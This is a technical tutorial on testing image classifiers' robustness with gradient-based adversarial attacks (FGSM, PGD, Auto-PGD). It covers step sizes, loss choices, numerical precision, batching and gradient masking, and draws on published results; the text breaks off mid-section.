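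"Adversarial Examples in the Physical World" compared FGSM with the basic iterative method on Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier, using all 50,000 validation images. FGSM roughly halved the network's accuracy even at the smallest budgets. The iterative method did more damage at budgets below 48, with less visible changes. Above that it stopped improving, while FGSM reduced accuracy almost to zero at a budget of 128, where its changes made the images unrecognisable. The iterative method could have reached every FGSM example, so it must have been missing adversarial examples at those budgets.

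Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio's next paper, *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (2016), showed why a one-step test is not enough for a model trained on one-step attacks. They trained Inception v3 on examples made with a single step towards the class that the network considered least likely. At a budget of 16, the trained network classified 73.9% of images correctly under that one-step attack. Under the iterative version, its accuracy was 1.5%, compared with 0.7% for a network with ordinary training. Training on iterative examples gave no benefit, and they suggested that much larger models might be necessary.

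The following year, Mądry and colleagues did benefit from it. They treated the iterative attack as a case of projected gradient descent, a standard method for constrained optimisation, and added random starts and restarts. Textbook PGD steps along the gradient itself, whereas the attack uses the gradient's sign, as FGSM does. Mądry and colleagues also found that network size matters. Small networks trained on PGD examples ended up predicting the same class for every input, although the same networks could learn the task from unaltered images.

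### The min-max formulation

To train a robust network, Mądry and colleagues replace the loss on each input with the worst loss that an attacker could cause, and look for the weights θ that make its average small:

minimise over θ the average over (x, y) of [ maximum over allowed δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

The formula combines attack (the inner maximisation) and defence (the outer minimisation) in one problem. A successful defence would make the inner maximum small. When it is small for a given input, every allowed change to that input leaves the loss small, including changes found by attacks not yet invented.

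That guarantee depends on the true maximum, and PGD gives only a lower bound on it.

Each training step runs PGD on a batch of inputs, then updates the weights using the gradient of the loss on the attacked inputs, treating them as ordinary training data. After the update, a different change may be the worst one, so it is not obvious that the step reduces the worst-case loss. Mądry and colleagues appealed to Danskin's theorem, a classical result about functions defined as a maximum. When a single δ gives the maximum, the theorem allows us to compute the gradient at that δ as though it were fixed. They further concluded that stepping against the gradient at any worst-case δ lowers the worst-case loss.

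*Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training* (Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues, 2023) gave a counterexample to that conclusion. An update can increase the worst-case loss when two allowed changes tie for the highest loss. Suppose a model has a single weight w, and the two changes produce losses of 1 + w and 1 − w. At w = 0 both losses are 1. An update based on the first change lowers w, say to −0.1. The first loss falls to 0.9, but the second rises to 1.1, so the worst-case loss has increased. A smaller update would also increase it, but by less.

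The correction affects the theory of adversarial training more than the use of PGD as a test, because testing never changes the weights. It has also not displaced PGD training. Latorre and colleagues' alternative raised robustness faster early in training on CIFAR-10, but PGD training still did better on networks that combine ReLU units with batch normalisation. They write that current theory cannot explain why.

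### What the 100,000 restarts found

PGD climbs the loss from its starting point, and the loss of a deep network can have many peaks. Earlier researchers had concluded that the inner maximisation was intractable and used linear approximations such as FGSM instead. Mądry and colleagues examined the peaks directly by running PGD from 100,000 random points around each of five MNIST images and five CIFAR-10 images, continuing each run until the loss levelled off. They did this for networks with ordinary training and for adversarially trained ones.

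For each image and network, the final losses fell within a narrow range, with no extreme outliers. The losses were much smaller on the adversarially trained networks. But the runs had found more than one peak. The distances between the final points were close to those expected between random points in the allowed region. For a CIFAR-10 image at a budget of 8/255, that is an ℓ2 distance of about 1.4, out of a maximum of about 3.5. The changes to the image were nearly at right angles to each other. On the straight line between two peaks, the loss dipped in the middle but stayed well above its value at a random point.

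Some of the successful changes pointed against the gradient at the original image. A linear approximation predicts that such changes will lower the loss, so FGSM could not have found them.

The loss also levelled off after a few steps. Durgule likewise saw loss curves flatten before the twentieth step in 2026. A flat curve shows that the run has settled, but the loss may still be far from the worst case, as the oscillation in the one-feature example shows on a small scale.

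Durgule argues that the average loss during an attack is a poor guide to robustness. Two networks, trained at budgets of 0.1 and 0.2, ended with similar average losses (0.388 and 0.440) but very different robust accuracies at a budget of 0.2 (8.4% and 68.2%). However, the losses came from attacks at a budget of 0.1, where the networks' robust accuracies were also similar (73.0% and 75.3%). The comparison therefore gives little reason to think that average loss is a poor guide to robustness, and is better evidence that a result at one budget does not carry over to another.

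### The original results

The first table gives Mądry and colleagues' 2017 results for an MNIST network that they trained on PGD examples. The budget was 0.3 and the step size was 0.01.

| Attack on the MNIST network | Steps | Starts | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 98.8% |
| FGSM | 1 | – | 95.6% |
| PGD | 40 | 1 | 93.2% |
| PGD | 100 | 1 | 91.8% |
| PGD | 40 | 20 | 90.4% |
| PGD | 100 | 20 | 89.3% |

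The error rate was 4.4% under FGSM and 10.7% under the strongest PGD attack, so the one-step test found fewer than half of the errors. With a single start, increasing the number of steps from 40 to 100 lowered accuracy by 1.4 percentage points. This may be partly because 40 steps of 0.01 can move a feature by at most 0.4, while its range is 0.6 wide. Using 20 starts instead of one lowered accuracy by 2.8 points at 40 steps and 2.5 points at 100.

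Restarts can change robust accuracy even though they all reach a similar loss, because robust accuracy depends on which side of a boundary each input ends up on. If an input's worst-case loss is just above the level at which the model fails, small differences between runs decide whether the attack succeeds. Restarts matter most for these borderline inputs, even if they barely change the average loss.

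The second table covers three CIFAR-10 networks with the same design but different training. The budget was 8 and the step size was 2, on a pixel scale from 0 to 255.

| Training of the CIFAR-10 network | No attack | FGSM | PGD, 7 steps | PGD, 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered images | 95.2% | 32.7% | 4.1% | 3.5% |
| FGSM examples | 90.3% | 95.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| PGD examples | 87.3% | 56.1% | 50.0% | 45.8% |

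The middle row shows the risk of relying on FGSM most clearly. The network was more accurate on FGSM examples than on unaltered images, and a tester who ran only FGSM would have ranked it far above the other two. But under seven steps of PGD, it misclassified every image. Mądry and colleagues attribute this to the network overfitting to the narrow set of examples that FGSM produces.

The PGD-trained network's robust accuracy was about 10 points higher under FGSM than under 20-step PGD. With seven steps of PGD, the number used in training, it was 4 points higher than with 20. Testing a model with the same attack used to train it can therefore overestimate its robustness, even if that attack is PGD.

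The accuracy levels are now mainly of historical interest, but the comparison between attacks on one network has lasted better.

### The universality conjecture

Based on the restart study, Mądry and colleagues conjectured that no first-order attack would find significantly higher peaks in the loss than PGD. A first-order attack uses only the loss and its gradient with respect to the input. If the conjecture holds, a model that withstands PGD also withstands every other attack of this kind. They compared the idea to cryptography, which aims for security against attackers with limited computing power. Here the limit is on the information the attacker uses, and they argued that this was reasonable because most optimisation in machine learning is first-order.

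Their other evidence came from different attacks on the PGD-trained networks. One was PGD with a loss function from Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner, based on the gap between logits. On CIFAR-10, 30 steps of this attack left 46.8% accuracy, compared with 45.8% for 20 steps of ordinary PGD. On MNIST, 40 steps from one start left 94.0%, compared with 93.2% for ordinary PGD. These results fit the conjecture, but the attacks closely resembled PGD, which the networks had been trained against.

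#### Peaks that random restarts miss

Mądry and colleagues acknowledge that their study does not rule out isolated peaks with a much higher loss. If more than about 0.003% of starting points led to such a peak, 100,000 random starts would have had at least a 95% chance of finding it. But when there are hundreds of features, the share of starting points that lead to a peak can easily be smaller than that. For example, if PGD reached a peak only when each of twenty particular features started in the correct half of its range, about one start in a million would lead there.

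The gaps that Tjeng and colleagues found with their exact solver also appear on a network trained on PGD examples. On this small MNIST network, PGD caused errors on 9.03% of test images at a budget of 0.1, and the true rate was 9.74%. For another design, which they trained by a different method at four budgets, the share of errors that PGD missed grew with the budget:

| Budget | Errors found by PGD | True error rate | Share of errors missed |
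|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 4.11% | 4.38% | 6% |
| 0.2 | 9.54% | 10.68% | 11% |
| 0.3 | 22.70% | 25.79% | 12% |
| 0.4 | 39.22% | 48.98% | 20% |

These gaps do not refute the conjecture, because the solver is not a first-order attack and may find examples that no first-order attack could. But because of the gaps, a tester should not take the conjecture to mean that PGD finds the true worst case.

#### Attacks that do not use gradients

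A network that resists PGD may still be vulnerable to attacks that only observe its outputs if its gradients point the wrong way. Mądry and colleagues expected resistance to PGD to give even more protection against such attacks, because they have less information. They reported that their MNIST network, trained on ℓ∞ PGD examples, kept quite good accuracy under ℓ2 PGD even at a budget of 4.5. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* tested a comparable network with several ℓ2 attacks, some of which use no gradients. Its accuracy was 90.3% under ℓ∞ attacks at a budget of 0.3, but only 13.6% under ℓ2 attacks at a budget of 2.0. The two networks are not identical, but such a low accuracy at less than half the ℓ2 budget suggests that ℓ2 PGD had missed many adversarial examples.

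#### Better first-order attacks

The conjecture is only that other attacks will not do "significantly" better than PGD, which leaves room for small improvements. *mnist challenge* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) invited other researchers to attack a similar MNIST network. PGD with 100 steps and 50 restarts left the network with 89.62% accuracy, and the best attack added to the leaderboard over the next four years lowered that to 88.00%. But this network had been trained against PGD, and the PGD test used well-studied settings and 50 restarts. The conjecture does not cover a PGD test with too few steps, a badly chosen step size or a loss whose gradient vanishes.

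## Choosing the step size, loss and numerical settings

A PGD test requires choosing a step size, a number of steps, a number of restarts and a loss, as well as software settings for number formats and batches. A poor choice usually weakens the attack, which makes the model look more robust than it is. The code still runs without an error, so the tester has to check the results for signs of trouble.

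### Step size

If the step is too short, the loss is still rising when the PGD run ends. If the step is too long, PGD can jump back and forth over a peak, as in the one-feature example, and the loss levels off too low. It is therefore safer to repeat the test at several step sizes and compare the robust accuracies.

No fixed step size suits every model. Croce and Hein ran ℓ∞ PGD on 43 models with step sizes of ε/10, ε/4 and 2ε, using 100 iterations and five restarts. With the cross-entropy loss, a CIFAR-10 model by Shafahi and colleagues had 44.45% accuracy at the smallest step size and 48.83% at the largest. A model by Zhang and Wang had 67.38% at the smallest and 57.31% at the largest, so a tester who always used ε/10 would have overestimated its accuracy under attack by at least 10 points.

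A signed step of 2ε takes each feature with a non-zero gradient to one end of its range. Croce and Hein suggest that PGD then works like an informed random search, which helps when the gradient is unreliable. If 2ε works clearly better than shorter steps, the tester should suspect that the model's gradients are unreliable.

#### How Auto-PGD adjusts the step

Auto-PGD, which Croce and Hein introduced, starts with long steps and shortens them when progress stalls. The tester chooses only the loss and the number of steps. Under an ℓ∞ budget it works as follows:

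1. Start with a step size of 2ε.
2. Take an ordinary signed step and project the result onto the allowed region. Move 75% of the way to that point, add 25% of the previous movement, and project again. The second term is called momentum.
3. At each checkpoint, halve the step size if fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss. Also halve it if the last checkpoint left the step size unchanged and the best loss has not improved since.
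4. After halving, go back to the point with the highest loss so far and continue from there.

The first checkpoint comes after 22% of the steps. Each later interval is 3 percentage points shorter than the one before, with a minimum of 6 points. In a run of 100 steps, the checkpoints fall at steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. The long first interval lets the attack explore the whole region. Returning to the best point makes sense because short steps can search only nearby. If Auto-PGD halved the step at all eight checkpoints, it would end at ε/128.

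The checkpoints depend on the planned number of steps, so the first 100 steps of a 1,000-step run differ from a 100-step run. The loss in the 1,000-step run rises more slowly at first but ends higher.

#### The comparison on 43 models

Croce and Hein compared Auto-PGD with six versions of fixed-step PGD, using three step sizes with and without momentum. They used cross-entropy and two losses based directly on the logits, the margin loss and the logits-ratio loss. For every loss, PGD with momentum and a step of ε/4 was most often the strongest of the six, so the fixed-step column in the table gives the results for that version.

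| Loss | Average robust accuracy, fixed step | Average robust accuracy, Auto-PGD | Models on which Auto-PGD beat all six fixed-step attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 54.84% | 54.00% | 32 of 43 |
| Margin | 50.42% | 49.46% | 37 of 43 |
| Logits-ratio | 50.47% | 48.53% | 35 of 43 |

Auto-PGD lowered the average by one or two points. Changing the loss from cross-entropy to margin lowered it by more than four points, but three models account for about three quarters of that difference. On most models, changing the loss had little effect.

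Auto-PGD was weaker than fixed-step attacks mainly on models where a fixed step of 2ε worked best. On Zhang and Wang's model with cross-entropy loss, Auto-PGD left 62.03% accuracy, while the fixed step of 2ε left 57.31%.

*AttackBench* (2024), a benchmark of gradient-based attacks, also supports using a changing step size, since none of its top-ranked attacks used a fixed one. Nearly all of them also normalised or projected the gradient, so the length of the step did not depend on the gradient's size.

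### Number of steps

With a fixed step size, the number of steps times the step size should be at least 2ε, so that a feature starting at one end of its allowed range can reach the other. For ε = 8/255 and a step size of 2/255, that means at least eight steps. More may be needed because the gradient may change direction along the way.

*Indicators of Attack Failure* (Pintor, Demetrio et al., 2021) gives a test for whether an attack run stopped too early. The tester records the best loss found so far at each step, then divides the improvement over the last ten steps by the improvement over the whole run. A result of 1% or more means the attack has not converged. For example, if the best loss rose from 0.2 to 1.2 over the run, and from 1.17 to 1.2 over the last ten steps, the result is 3% and the run needs more steps or a larger step size. The paper cites two published defences whose flawed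 evaluations used only 7 and 10 steps of PGD.

Once the loss has levelled off, extra steps of the same size add little. Croce and Hein ran fixed-step PGD for 1,000 steps and saw the loss level off early at all but the smallest step sizes, so a high step count does not show that an attack is strong.

#### Signals along the run

Durgule asked which measurements along a PGD run show how robust a model is. For each Fashion-MNIST network, Durgule recorded the loss, the agreement between successive gradients, and the first step at which the network made an error. The attacks used 3,000 correctly classified images per network, one random start per image, and an attack budget of 0.1.

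Agreement between gradients was a poor guide to robustness. Cosine similarity measures this agreement, with 1 meaning that the gradients point in the same direction and 0 that they are at right angles. At the first step, the similarity averaged 0.758 on the network trained at 0.1 and 0.198 on the one trained at 0.2, yet the two networks were almost equally robust at the attack budget.

Durgule concludes that the step of first failure separates the networks best. It clearly distinguishes the ordinary network, which mostly failed after the first update, but the evidence for the other two is weaker. In the full robustness test at a budget of 0.1, about 85% and 89% of the images that these two networks initially classified correctly survived, so most images must have lasted all 20 steps on both. The share that survives a run is also the robust accuracy of that run on those images.

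The timing of failures is still useful for checking the attack. If many inputs first fail in the last few steps, a longer run would probably find more errors.

#### Losing successes along the way

A PGD run can fool the model at one step and still count as a failure if the code returns only the last point. Pintor and colleagues found this flaw in the PGD implementations of four popular libraries (Foolbox, CleverHans, ART and Torchattacks). A tester can fix it with a wrapper that checks every point and keeps any that fools the model.

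A poor implementation can also weaken Auto-PGD. In *AttackBench*, the AdvLib version ranked among the best attacks and the ART version among the worst. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025), a follow-up covering 102 attacks, reports that one attack's optimality score on CIFAR-10 was 90.9% in AdvLib but 26% in ART. The score measures how close an attack comes to the best known result. A tester can check a library before relying on it by running its attack on a public model with a known robust accuracy.

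### Restarts

The number of restarts a test needs depends on how often a single start succeeds. If each random start has a 20% chance of success on some input, five starts would all fail about 33% of the time, and twenty about 1%.

The tester can check whether there are enough restarts by recording the combined robust accuracy after each one. If the latest restart still lowered it noticeably, more are needed.

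Restarts help when different starting points lead to different results. They do little if the gradient is zero almost everywhere, because a new start usually has a zero gradient too. In that case the tester should change the loss.

### The loss

#### How cross-entropy fails on confident models

Write z_y for the logit of the true class and p_y for its probability. With two classes, where z_r is the logit of the other class, the input gradient of the cross-entropy loss is:

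(1 − p_y) × (gradient of z_r − gradient of z_y)

The second factor gives the direction that increases the wrong class's score relative to the correct class's. The first factor only scales this direction, but it can become too small for the computer to store.

If the true class's logit leads by 10, 1 − p_y is about 4.5 × 10⁻⁵, which causes no difficulty. If it leads by 200, the model makes the same decision, but 1 − p_y is about e⁻²⁰⁰, or 1.4 × 10⁻⁸⁷. The smallest positive number in 32-bit arithmetic is about 1.4 × 10⁻⁴⁵, so the value underflows to zero. Every entry of the input gradient is then zero, and because the sign of zero is zero, neither FGSM nor PGD moves the input.

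Large logits can arise without any defence. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) attacked ordinary classifiers that decide whether a voter has marked a bubble on a ballot. For one, a ResNet-20 convolutional network trained on clearly filled or empty bubbles, the gradient was exactly zero at the first PGD step for all 1,000 images tested. Even when the budget let the attacker replace the whole image, Auto-PGD with cross-entropy left the network's accuracy at 100%, whereas a loss based on the gap between the logits reduced it to 0%.

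At a budget of 8/255, this network kept 100% accuracy under attacks with either loss, so a zero gradient shows that the attack has not tested the model, not that the model is weak at the budget of interest. A second ResNet-20, whose training data included ambiguous marks, had 30.4% accuracy at 8/255 under the cross-entropy attack and 0% under the attack with the other loss.

Pintor and colleagues recommend checking for zero gradients on a small random sample before running the full attack. The check takes one backward pass per input.

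#### Rescaling the logits

Dividing all the logits by the same positive number does not change which is largest, so the model makes the same decisions. But dividing by 100 reduces a logit gap of 200 to 2, and 1 − p_y becomes about 0.12. The tester divides the logits only when computing the attack's loss.

Croce and Hein took a CIFAR-10 model by Atzmon and colleagues and divided its logits by 1, 10, 100 and 1,000. They ran 100 steps of PGD with cross-entropy on 1,000 images at a budget of 0.031. Without rescaling, almost every entry of the gradient was zero, so the attack had little effect and the model looked more robust than it was. Rescaling alone made the estimate of robustness much more accurate.

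Their robust accuracies for the same model on the full test set, measured under PGD without momentum, show how the problem looks to a tester. Clean accuracy was 81.30%.

| Loss | Step ε/10 | Step ε/4 | Step 2ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 78.94% | 78.94% | 78.94% |
| Margin | 40.37% | 40.28% | 42.30% |
| Logits-ratio | 57.45% | 51.99% | 44.62% |

A twentyfold change in step size made no difference under cross-entropy, even with five restarts. When a result does not change at all with the attack settings, the attack is probably not moving most of the inputs.

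#### The margin loss and the logits-ratio loss

The margin loss, from Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner, is the largest wrong logit minus the true one:

margin loss = max over i ≠ y of z_i − z_y

The margin loss is positive when the model is wrong and negative when it is right. Its gradient has no factor of 1 − p_y, so high confidence alone cannot make the gradient vanish. But multiplying the logits by a constant scales the loss by the same amount, so extreme rescaling could still cause numerical trouble.

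Croce and Hein introduced the difference-of-logits-ratio (DLR) loss to remove that dependence. Write z₍₁₎ and z₍₃₎ for the largest and third-largest logits. Then:

DLR loss = (max over i ≠ y of z_i − z_y) / (z₍₁₎ − z₍₃₎)

For logits of 2, 1 and 0, where the first class is the correct one, the margin loss is −1, the DLR loss is −1/2 and the cross-entropy is 0.41. Multiplying the logits by 100 changes the margin loss to −100 and reduces the cross-entropy to about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴, but leaves the DLR loss at −1/2.

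The targeted version uses the gap between the target class's logit and the true class's, and replaces z₍₃₎ with the average of the third- and fourth-largest logits. It therefore needs at least four classes, while the untargeted version needs at least three. For the two-class ballot models, *Busting the Paper Ballot* kept only the numerator, which is the margin loss.

Neither the margin loss nor the DLR loss is always better. Croce and Hein compared the strongest attack for each loss and found that the margin loss was up to 21 percentage points worse than DLR and never more than 5 points better. But on Atzmon and colleagues' model with a step of ε/10, DLR was 17 points worse. One possible reason is that the DLR loss can rise without the input getting closer to being misclassified. If the third logit in the example falls from 0 to −2, the loss rises from −1/2 to −1/4, although the true class's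 logit is still 1 higher than the next largest.

Cross-entropy is still worth using. Auto-PGD did better with cross-entropy than with DLR in all nine of the same study's tests on randomised models, whose answers vary from run to run. Croce and Hein point out that cross-entropy keeps lowering the model's confidence in the true class, which helps when a single wrong answer might not recur. A sensible test attacks each input with both cross-entropy and a logit-based loss, and counts the input as a failure if either attack succeeds.

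#### Choosing the scale at each step

A single divisor for the logits may be too small for one input and too large for another. Yu and Xu's earlier MIFPE loss divides the logits by the current gap between the two largest, so the rescaled gap is always 1. In *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks* (2025), Yu, Xu and colleagues instead choose a new rescaled gap t at every step. They pick the value that makes the main part of the gradient largest, to keep it well above the rounding error.

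With two classes, the size of the gradient is proportional to t/(1 + eᵗ), which peaks at a gap of about 1.28. The peak is less than 4% higher than the value at a gap of 1, so the refinement should make little difference. That agrees with their experiments. On a large CIFAR-10 model, 100 steps of PGD with momentum and a shrinking step size left these accuracies:

| Loss | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
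| Cross-entropy | 67.96% |
| DLR | 66.78% |
| Margin | 66.70% |
| Cross-entropy, rescaled gap of 1 | 65.96% |
| Cross-entropy, gap chosen at each step | 65.95% |

AutoAttack, with at least 4,900 steps, left 65.87% accuracy, and a single attack with rescaled logits that took little compute came within 0.1 points of that. The new loss did much worse on a CIFAR-10 model trained by a method called MMA, where it left 47.05% accuracy and AutoAttack left 39.76%.

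Yu and colleagues attribute the weakness of cross-entropy to floating-point error. That explanation is convincing for Atzmon and colleagues' model, but less certain for the two-point gain on the large model. With more than two classes, rescaling also changes how much weight each wrong class has in the gradient, which could improve the attack even in exact arithmetic. Running the original loss in 64-bit arithmetic would separate the two effects.

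### Numerical precision

Precision can fail in two stages as the model becomes more confident in the correct class. Backpropagation through cross-entropy starts from the difference between the model's probabilities and the one-hot label. With two classes, this difference is p_y − 1 for the true class and 1 − p_y for the wrong class. These entries should be equal and opposite, but the first can round to zero much sooner than the second.

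In 32-bit arithmetic, p_y rounds to exactly 1 once the true class's logit leads by about 17. The first entry is then zero, so the attack is still directed at raising the wrong logit but no longer at lowering the true one. The second entry stays nonzero until the gap is much larger, because floating-point formats represent very small numbers more finely than numbers close to 1. The table gives the approximate gap at which each entry becomes zero when the loss is computed in each format.

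| Format | True-class entry becomes zero | Wrong-class entry becomes zero |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit (half precision) | 8 | 10 to 17 |
| 32-bit | 17 | 87 to 104 |
| 64-bit | 37 | 708 to 745 |

The second column of gaps gives ranges because some hardware and software round the very smallest numbers to zero. In *Busting the Paper Ballot*, one ballot image produced logits of 49.2 and −48.6, and its gradient was zero. The gap of 97.8 falls inside the 32-bit range. A similar-looking image with a gap of 36.6 had a non-zero gradient.

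In their error analysis, Yu and colleagues treat rounding error as a fixed amount, up to 2⁻²³ in 32-bit arithmetic. This is appropriate for the subtraction p_y − 1, but it overstates the error in the wrong-class entry, which keeps its relative precision when it is small.

Some graphics processors also use a format called TensorFloat-32 to speed up 32-bit calculations. It covers the same range as standard 32-bit numbers but keeps only 10 bits of the fractional part instead of 23. PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, uses it by default for convolutions on hardware that supports it. *Busting the Paper Ballot* reports that turning it off made training about ten times slower, but a robustness test takes far less computation than training, so the slowdown may be acceptable.

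A useful check is to repeat the attack in 64-bit arithmetic on a few hundred inputs that survived it. The whole backward pass has to use 64 bits, since a value of 10⁻⁸⁷ becomes zero again when converted to 32 bits. If the attack now succeeds on many of these inputs, the original result was partly a numerical error. If nothing changes, precision is probably not the problem, although logit gaps above about 700 would produce zero gradients even in 64 bits.

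### Attacking inputs in batches

Testers usually attack inputs in batches, because graphics processors handle a batch much faster than the same inputs one by one. Software often averages the loss over the N inputs in a batch. If the inputs do not affect one another, only one of the N terms in the average depends on a given input. The gradient with respect to that input is therefore 1/N times what it would be if the input were attacked alone.

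In exact arithmetic, scaling the gradient g by 1/N does not change an ℓ∞ step, which uses only the sign of g. It does not change an ℓ2 step either, because the factor cancels in g/‖g‖₂.

#### When a larger batch weakened the attack

In *Generating Adversarial Samples in Mini-Batches May Be Detrimental To Adversarial Robustness*, Redgrave and Crum (2023) found that larger batches made attacks weaker. They attacked four ImageNet classifiers using 10,000 images and batch sizes from 1 to 128. The largest effect was on Inception v3 under ℓ2 PGD with 32 steps, where the success rate fell from 94.54% at a batch size of 1 to 85.47% at 128. The effect was smaller under ℓ∞ attacks. Summing the losses instead of averaging them removed the effect.

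They blame vanishing gradients, arguing that averaging the loss over a batch shrinks each input's gradient until some of it disappears. The success of the summed loss supports this, but their formula for the ℓ2 step divides by the length of the gradient, which should cancel the shrinkage from averaging. Ordinary rounding cannot explain why gradients would vanish either, because all their batch sizes were powers of two, and dividing a binary number by a power of two is exact unless the result underflows.

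Dividing the gradient by a batch size of 128 lowers the logit gap at which it underflows to zero by ln 128, or about 4.9. The batch size would therefore make a difference only for inputs whose gap is less than about 4.9 below the original limit.

A safeguard against dividing by zero in the attack code could have a much larger effect. IRT SystemX's *Source code for advertrain.dependencies.cleverhans.utils* replaces any squared gradient length below 10⁻¹² with 10⁻¹², so gradients shorter than 10⁻⁶ produce less than a full step. For example, an input whose gradient has a length of 10⁻⁵ gets a full step when attacked alone. If the loss is averaged over a batch of 128, that length falls to about 7.8 × 10⁻⁸ and the step is only 8% as long as it should be.

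This would explain why summing the losses helped. It would also explain why the ℓ2 attacks suffered most, since the ℓ∞ step uses the sign of the gradient and needs no such safeguard. Redgrave and Crum do not say which attack code they used, so this remains a hypothesis. A tester can check for the problem by measuring the length of each step before projection, which under an ℓ2 budget should equal the chosen step size for every input.

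The code must also compute the gradient's length separately for each input. If it uses one length for the whole batch, inputs with large gradients account for most of the movement and the others barely move. Summing the losses does not fix this.

Redgrave and Crum also ran the attacks in 16-bit arithmetic, which weakened them at every batch size. With large batches, 16-bit attacks on the summed loss were often stronger than 32-bit attacks on the averaged loss.

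#### Batch normalisation in training mode

The argument about the factor of 1/N assumes that each input's loss depends on that input alone. Batch normalisation breaks this assumption if the model is in training mode, because the layer subtracts the current batch's average from each value and divides by the batch's standard deviation. With a standard deviation of 2, a value of 4 becomes 1 if the batch average is 2, but −1 if the average is 6.

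In training mode, batch normalization uses averages from the current batch, so changing one input changes the outputs for the others. The gradient for each input includes its effect on the rest of the batch, so the attack no longer searches for the worst change to that input alone. This can raise or lower the measured accuracy, which then doesn't describe the deployed model, since that model normally uses averages stored during training. Each forward pass in training mode usually updates those stored averages too, so the test gradually alters the model.

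Switching the model to evaluation mode fixes this and still allows backpropagation to the input. To confirm the fix, the tester can run one input alone and then in two different batches. Its logits should agree apart from tiny rounding differences. They will also differ if the code has left on dropout, which randomly switches off units during training.

### Settings to start from

These settings are a reasonable starting point for an ℓ∞ or ℓ2 test of an image classifier.

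| Choice | Starting point | Sign of trouble | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step size | Auto-PGD, or ε/4 with momentum | Robust accuracy changes a lot with step size | Use the strongest result for each input; if 2ε is clearly best, investigate the gradients |
| Number of steps | 100 | Best loss still rising by 1% or more of its total gain over the last ten steps, or many late failures | Run longer, or lengthen a fixed step that is too short |
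| Result kept | Any success at any step | The last point is classified correctly but an earlier one was not | Wrap the attack so that it keeps every success |
| Restarts | 5 | The latest restart still lowers robust accuracy | Add restarts for the surviving inputs |
| Loss | Cross-entropy and DLR; margin instead of DLR for two classes | Zero gradients, or the same accuracy at every step size | Use the margin loss or rescale the logits |
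| Precision | 32-bit, with TensorFloat-32 off | More inputs fail in 64-bit arithmetic | Rescale the logits or run the whole attack in 64-bit |
| Batch loss | Sum over inputs, with a separate gradient length for each | Success rate falls as the batch grows, or ℓ2 steps are too short | Check the safeguard against division by zero |
| Model mode | Evaluation | An input's logits depend on the rest of the batch | Switch off training behaviour in every layer and reload the saved weights and averages |

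## Recognising a pass caused by misleading gradients

Gradient masking occurs when a model has adversarial examples but its gradients do not lead to them. FGSM and PGD both follow the input gradient, so a masked model can pass either test without being robust. Masking can be a numerical accident, as when the cross-entropy gradient underflows to zero. It can also develop during training or come from a defence that includes an operation with no useful gradient.

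### Masking that a network learns

Adversarial training with FGSM lowers the loss at one changed version of each input. The loss can fall because the network has become robust, or because its loss surface has curved so that the gradient at the original input points towards a harmless change while harmful ones remain elsewhere within the budget. The network scores well on an FGSM test in both cases.

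Goodfellow and colleagues reduced a maxout network's error on FGSM examples from 89.4% to 17.9% by training it on such examples. Training with every pixel moved up or down by ε at random only reduced the error to 86.2%. But the improvement is hard to interpret because all the attacks in the comparison used FGSM. The trained network also made slightly more errors (19.6%) on FGSM examples computed on the original network than on those computed from its own gradient. An attacker who has the network's own gradient should do better than one without it, so the small difference hints at some gradient masking.

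Mądry and colleagues later tested such networks with PGD and found that FGSM training at large budgets did not make them robust to it. Their FGSM-trained CIFAR-10 network misclassified every image under PGD but was more accurate on FGSM examples than on unaltered images. This higher accuracy is a symptom of *label leaking*. FGSM computes its step from the true label and produces only one change per image, so the change can carry a trace of the label that the network learns to use. At smaller budgets, the loss is often close enough to linear that FGSM finds nearly the same examples as PGD, which makes FGSM training more reasonable.

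#### Catastrophic overfitting

FGSM training sometimes works for a while and then fails suddenly. Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, named this failure *catastrophic overfitting*. They trained CIFAR-10 networks on one-step examples at a budget of 8/255, varying the starting point and the step size. They tested each network using PGD with 50 steps and 10 restarts.

| Start of the training attack | Step size | Typical change per feature | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD |
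|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original image | 8/255 | 8/255 | 85.18% | 0.00% |
| Random | 8/255 | 6.5/255 | 85.32% | 44.01% |
| Random | 10/255 | 7.1/255 | 83.81% | 46.06% |
| Random | 16/255 | 8/255 | 86.05% | 0.00% |

Clean accuracy does not reveal the failure, since the two networks with no robustness classified unaltered images about as accurately as the others. A network trained with PGD reached 50.69% under the same test, but training took 69 minutes instead of about 12.

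Wong and colleagues suggested that a random start helps by giving the network more varied examples. Plain FGSM moves every feature by exactly ε, so the network trains only on the corners of the allowed region. Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested this idea in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) by moving every PGD training example to a corner. The resulting networks reached 50.64% accuracy under PGD, compared with 50.48% after ordinary PGD training, so variety does not explain why a random start helps.

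They propose instead that a random start helps by making the change smaller. With a budget ε and a step size α of at most 2ε, the average squared change per feature after a random start, a signed step and projection is:

ε²/3 + α²/2 − α³/(6ε)

The square root of this formula gives the typical changes for the random starts in the table. A step of 10/255 produces a typical change of only 7.1/255, and this smaller change keeps the linear approximation more accurate. A step of 16/255 always moves each feature to the edge of its range, which cancels the benefit. Consistent with this explanation, plain FGSM training with a step of 7/255 and no randomness gave 45.35% under PGD, almost the same as the 45.60% with a random start. Plain FGSM with the full step gave 36.35%. All three figures come from networks whose training stopped before any collapse.

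A random start only raises the budget at which the failure occurs. In Andriushchenko and Flammarion's experiments, training with random starts worked up to 9/255 but gave 0% accuracy under PGD at 10/255. Stopping early avoids the collapse but gives a weaker model than PGD training, with 22.24% accuracy at 16/255 compared with 30.65%.

#### What happens to the gradients

Andriushchenko and Flammarion followed one CIFAR-10 network through the collapse, which took place around the 23rd pass through the training data.

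| Measurement on test images | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy under FGSM | 43.5% | 86.7% |
| Accuracy under PGD | 40.1% | 0.0% |
| Gradient alignment | 0.95 | 0.05 |

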